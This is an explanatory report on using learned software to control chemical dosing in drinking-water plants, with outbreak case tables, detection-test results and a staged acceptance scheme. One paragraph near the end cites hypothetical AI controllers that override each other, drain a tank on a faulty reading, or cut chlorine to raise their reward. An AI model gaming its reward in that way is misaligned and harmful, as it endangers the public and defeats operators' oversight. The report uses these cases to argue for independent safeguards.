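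| Sydney, 1998 | Parasite counts, after days | Does not act; turbidity stayed low | Nothing | Health officials to judge the counts | Low; the danger is disputed |
| Walkerton, 2000 | No chlorine residual, within minutes | Prevents it | A higher dose, up to the pump's limit | Staff to provide a treated backup well | High |
| North Battleford, 2001 | Poor settling, on the first day, by a manual test | Turbidity limit helps a little; a restart condition prevents it | Almost nothing | The manager to keep the plant off | Medium |
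| Flint, 2014 | No orthophosphate, from the first day | Prevents much of it if someone has set a minimum dose | Probably omits orthophosphate too | Engineers and regulators to require it | Medium |
| Havelock North, 2016 | Perhaps turbidity at the bore | Might shorten it | Nothing; there was no treatment | The council to install treatment | Low for the limit, high for dosing |
| Sandy, 2019 | Fluoride tank losing weight, within two hours | Prevents it | Nothing | A technician to find the fault | High |
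| Gorey, 2021 | Almost no chlorine, within an hour | Prevents most illness but soon empties the pipes | Nothing; the pumps were broken | A fitter to repair the pumps | High |
| Ballymore Eustace, 2021 | Alum flow alarm, at once | Closing the affected filters keeps most unsafe water in | Nothing; the pumps had filled with air | Operators to call the health service | Medium |
| Jackson, 2022 | Staff shortages, years before | No help; the harm was losing the water | Perhaps better doses in the flood | The city and state to pay for staff and pumps | Medium |
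| Pembury, 2025 | Dissolved aluminium, within hours, had there been a meter | Stops bad water, but customers still lose their supply | Perhaps more of the wrong coagulant | Staff to bring in another coagulant | Low; the cause is disputed |

An automatic stop would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the harm at Milwaukee, Walkerton, Sandy, Gorey and Ballymore Eustace. At North Battleford and Flint, it would have needed a limit that nobody had set. Learned dosing might have helped at Walkerton and Jackson, though an ordinary feedback controller would have done the same job at Walkerton.

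The comparison is somewhat unfair to learned dosing because the table includes only cases where something broke, so it omits any benefit on ordinary days. It also omits failures that learned software might cause, since none of these plants ran it.

### Published tests on real plant data

The largest published test of this kind is the EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013). It tested programs that raise an alert when they detect unusual water in the pipe network. Four US utilities supplied a year of readings from six monitoring stations. Developers trained their programs on the first three months, and the EPA ran them on the rest after adding 576 simulated contaminations, which shifted chlorine, conductivity and other measurements as each contaminant would. The readings also contained 13 real anomalies. Sixteen teams registered, but eight soon withdrew and three more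 left after seeing their own results at one station.

| Program | Stations | Simulated events detected | Real anomalies detected | False alerts per station per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 6 | 70% | 4 of 13 | 0.92 |
| OptiEDS | 6 | 70% | 8 of 13 | 1.19 |
| ana::tool | 4 | 46% | 1 of 12 | 0.12 |
| BlueBox | 3 | 82% | 2 of 9 | 0.35 |
| Event Monitor | 3 | 78% | 1 of 4 | 2.41 |

Pooled across programs, the detection rate was 69% for simulated events and 31% for real ones. The second figure is rough because there were few real anomalies and several programs were tested on the same ones, but the gap suggests that testing software only on simulated events can overstate its performance. The programs also could not safely control a valve, because even the one with the fewest alarms would have stopped the water about every eight days. The EPA described the results as likely a worst case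 because it had chosen difficult stations and some programs ran without their usual features. A utility can run a similar test on its own data with EPA's downloadable *Event Detection System Deployment, Integration, and Evaluation System (EDDIES)*.

Sensor placement can matter more than the detection software. Cincinnati ran the CANARY software live at 15 sensor stations in its pipe network from January 2008 to June 2010. According to EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014), no contamination occurred, so the evaluators simulated 2,015 incidents in a model of the network. CANARY raised an alert in 643 of the 737 incidents that reached a station at a detectable level (87%), which was 32% of all the simulated incidents. Most of the missed incidents stayed in isolated parts of the network and did less harm.

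Researchers can also create the faults physically. For *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025), a team deliberately introduced errors in its own water treatment plant and recorded the traffic between the sensors and the controller. The team then replayed it through a network switch programmed to check whether the plant was behaving as expected. This is a good model for an acceptance test, although the team chose the faults itself.

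A replay can test monitoring and automatic stops, but it is a much weaker test of dosing. If the software would have added 30 mg/L of coagulant when staff added 20, the recorded turbidity no longer shows what would have happened next. Coblin and colleagues avoided this problem because their software only made predictions. They note that testing control software requires a simulated plant that reproduces the effects of the software's actions.

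An automated system can be tested on a simulated plant, but the simulation may leave out whatever its designers did not think of. Monsia and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in simulated chlorination in which the successful entries included hand-written rules as well as deep reinforcement learning. None of these tests used readings from an actual outbreak. For several outbreaks, the records are not good enough to use. Walkerton's staff invented readings, and Milwaukee's staff measured turbidity only every eight hours.

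### Comparing three designs

A designer can choose a fixed alarm with an automatic stop, learned dosing, or both. The table compares them using invented numbers. Suppose hand dosing goes dangerously wrong twice in five years, learned dosing halves that rate, and the automatic stop fails 1% of the times it is needed.

| Design | Dangerous dosing errors | Unsafe water reaches the town |
|---|---|---|
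| Hand dosing with an automatic stop | 2 in 5 years | Once in 250 years |
| Learned dosing alone | 1 in 5 years | Once in 5 years |
| Both, but a tenth of dosing errors come from a sensor that also misleads the stop | 1 in 5 years | Once in 46 years |
| Both, and the stop has its own sensor | 1 in 5 years | Once in 500 years |

Combining learned dosing with a stop is best only if the stop is independent. Otherwise, replacing careful hand dosing with better software would make a utility's water less safe. Even if learned dosing doubled the number of errors, an independent stop would limit unsafe water to about once in 125 years. The utility should therefore build and test the stop first, whatever it decides about dosing.

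*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) argues that a lack of performance guarantees hinders the use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. It proposes a control algorithm that uses learned advice and is meant to provide those guarantees. The algorithm schedules pumps to reduce energy use and carbon emissions, so its guarantees would not cover disinfection.

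### Whether instruments or institutions prevent outbreaks

The best evidence for instruments is that they can work when people fail to act, as Vartry's shutdown did when nobody answered its alarm. Supporters can also cite O'Connor's finding that monitors would have prevented the Walkerton outbreak. An automatic stop works once installed, whereas retraining staff and reforming a regulator take years.

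Others reply that institutions cause outbreaks and would neglect the instruments too. They can also cite O'Connor, who blamed the ministry for the missing monitors. Where instruments existed, staff often let them fail. Milwaukee's streaming current monitor was wrongly installed, and someone had disabled the alarm at O'Brien's Bridge. Cincinnati's monitoring system was a federal pilot with ample expert attention, but EPA found it available only 81.7% of the time. The detection software caused 3,795 hours of downtime, compared with 138 for the sensor stations and data system together.

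The second argument is right about causes, but it doesn't show that instruments are useless. If an automatic stop closes the valve when it loses power or its signal, neglect can leave people without water instead of letting them drink unsafe water for days. Richmond's filter valves needed working batteries to close, so when the batteries failed, the water kept running. Utilities can choose valves that close on failure, even though they cannot guarantee good maintenance. However, staff who face frequent false stops will bypass the device, so a bypass should alert the regulator automatically.

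A third group worries that learned control introduces new failures. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, who favour such software, describe two programs, one optimising pressure and the other energy, that constantly override each other. They also imagine a program that drains a tank because it interprets a faulty reading as demand from a fire crew. Bochman, in *AI Guardrails #1*, argues that AI can do harm while following its instructions exactly and using authorised access. Ordinary cybersecurity is designed to detect intruders and would miss, for example, a controller that cuts chlorine to increase its reward.

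Supporters answer that people also make dosing mistakes and cannot give the job constant attention. Martha White, RLCore's chief technology officer, told WaterWorld that operators don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. Such frequent adjustment is an advantage when a river changes gradually. But her co-founder, Ganesh Rao, said "we don't think the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm". The case for learned dosing rests on cheaper and steadier operation, and the outbreaks provide almost no evidence that it would have protected anyone. That is a reason to require successful tests at each stage of its introduction, but not to ban it.

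### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vendor reports that its software has run a plant for three years without a failure. If failures happen at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−rT). The highest rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ T

For three years, r is 1.0. The record rules out only rates above about one failure a year.

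| Record with no failures | Highest failure rate it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| One plant for 3 years | Once a year |
| One plant for 20 years | Once in 7 years |
| 43 plants for 1 year | Once in 14 years at each plant |
| 9,400 plant-years | 3.2 per 10,000 plants a year |

The last row uses Craun's outbreak rate for US surface water systems with filtration and disinfection in the 1980s. K-water had converted 43 plants by the end of 2025, and that many plants would need about 218 years without an outbreak to show that they were no worse than those systems. Plants that run the same program provide less evidence than the table suggests, because one faulty update could affect all of them.

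Even a badly run plant can have a clean record. Walkerton's staff under-chlorinated the water for years before the storm of May 2000 revealed the problem. Software should be judged by how many difficult days it has handled, and a dry year may not include any.

Past outbreaks do not provide enough suitable data to train an automated system. A sensor that reports every second produces about 32 million readings a year, probably none of them from an outbreak. The outbreaks with good records happened at plants whose water, equipment and chemicals differ from those of the plant being automated. Past outbreaks are also too few to show that a system is reliable. If software handled all eleven cases in the replay table correctly, and if they were a random sample of future failures, it could still miss up to 24% of such failures at 95% confidence. But the cases are not a random sample, and developers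 who have read the inquiries will already have designed for them.

Deliberate faults are more useful than past outbreaks because a tester can create as many as needed. If the system handles 59 varied faults without a miss, its miss rate for faults of that kind is below 5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 faults without a miss.

### Staged acceptance

The utility should give the software authority one stage at a time. The numbers below are illustrative.

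| Stage | What the software may do | Test | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | The plant's own worst weeks, kept out of training, and the past outbreaks | Every missed signal has a fixed limit or a named person to watch for it |
| Test bench | Control a simulated plant through real controllers | 299 injected faults and source changes | The software or an interlock catches every one |
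| Advisory running | Recommend doses | Twelve months that include a serious storm, with regular jar tests | Its doses are at least as good as the operators', including in the storm |
| Bounded authority | Change one chemical by up to 10% from the last jar-tested dose | Six months, at first only on shifts with a certified operator on site | No interlock has had to correct it |
| Wider authority | Control more chemicals, one at a time | The same again for each | Reviewed every year |

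The injected faults should include those that recur in outbreak inquiries, such as a frozen turbidity reading, a slowly drifting chlorine analyser, a blocked sample line that feeds two instruments, and a power cut. The tests should also cover a sudden fall in alkalinity, a new coagulant, and river water dirtier than any in the records. The tester should also inject faults in pairs, because outbreaks usually have more than one cause.

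The advisory stage has to test the operators too. The test team should occasionally insert a plainly wrong recommendation, such as half the usual dose, with the pump set so that it cannot deliver that dose. If operators accept many of these, the utility should not count their approval as a safeguard. If no serious storm arrives within twelve months, the advisory stage should continue until one does.

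Before the bounded stage, operators should run the plant at 90% and 110% of the normal dose and check every filter. A controller that stays at the edge of its range for an hour needs attention, because the water has probably changed more than the range allows.

The software should lose its authority automatically when:

- the water is unlike anything in the training data
- a sensor it relies on fails or disagrees with a second one
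- the dose has been at its limit for an hour
- an interlock has stopped the plant
- the power has failed.

The system then doses in fixed proportion to the flow, and an operator has a set time, such as an hour, to run a jar test. If nobody runs the test in time, the water stops.

After a change to the software or the coagulant, the utility returns the system to the test bench and then to advisory mode. This is awkward for products that keep learning, such as RLCore's, because the running program soon differs from the one the utility tested. Freezing the program indefinitely isn't safe either, since Coblin and colleagues found that a predictor that hardly updated was falling behind within three months. One compromise is to freeze the program in the plant while a copy learns from the same data. The copy then has to pass the fault tests and a short advisory period before it replaces the original.

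### Official guidance

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, including a water plant's SCADA system. The guidance is voluntary. WaterISAC passed it on to US water utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

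| Issue | What the agencies advise | Staged acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | First consider whether an established technology would do | Build the fixed limits and automatic stop first |
| Order of testing | Test equipment, then realistic systems with real hardware, then the live plant | The same, with a pass mark for each stage |
| Active control | Limit it without a human in the loop | Allow small dose changes without approval, with an operator on site at first |
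| Withdrawal | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | Names the triggers and a deadline for the operator |
| False alarms | Compare them with how often real events occur | Counts false stops over ordinary months |
| Updates | Keep refining the model with new data, and validate it in simulation before deployment | Also requires a new advisory period |

The largest difference is over active control. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which could be read strictly as advice against closed-loop dosing. Letting a controller set doses within limits is defensible only because the dose range is small and a separate stop protects the town. A plant without that stop should not use closed-loop dosing. The agencies also prefer to send data out of the plant without giving AI systems lasting access back in. That suits monitoring and advice, but a dosing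 controller has to send commands, so it should run inside the plant's own network and keep working if the internet connection fails.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. They give few numbers, so a utility that follows the guidance still has to decide how many faults to inject, how long to run in advisory mode and how many qualified staff it needs. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mainly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety certification that industrial plants require.

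In 2026, Carollo Engineers and its partners released a free guide, funded by the US Bureau of Reclamation, for plants that purify wastewater for drinking (Water Online, *Carollo Engineers And Partners Release Artificial Intelligence And Machine Learning Guidebook*, 2026). It covers fault detection, water quality forecasting and process optimisation, and many of its recommendations also apply to ordinary drinking water plants, according to Contractor's *New AI Guidebook Helps Water Utilities Evaluate Potable Reuse Technologies*. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz would widen the software's authority "as trust builds". Trust is a poor measure of readiness, because it also grows through a long dry spell in which nothing tests the software. The utility should base the decision on the faults and storms the software has handled.
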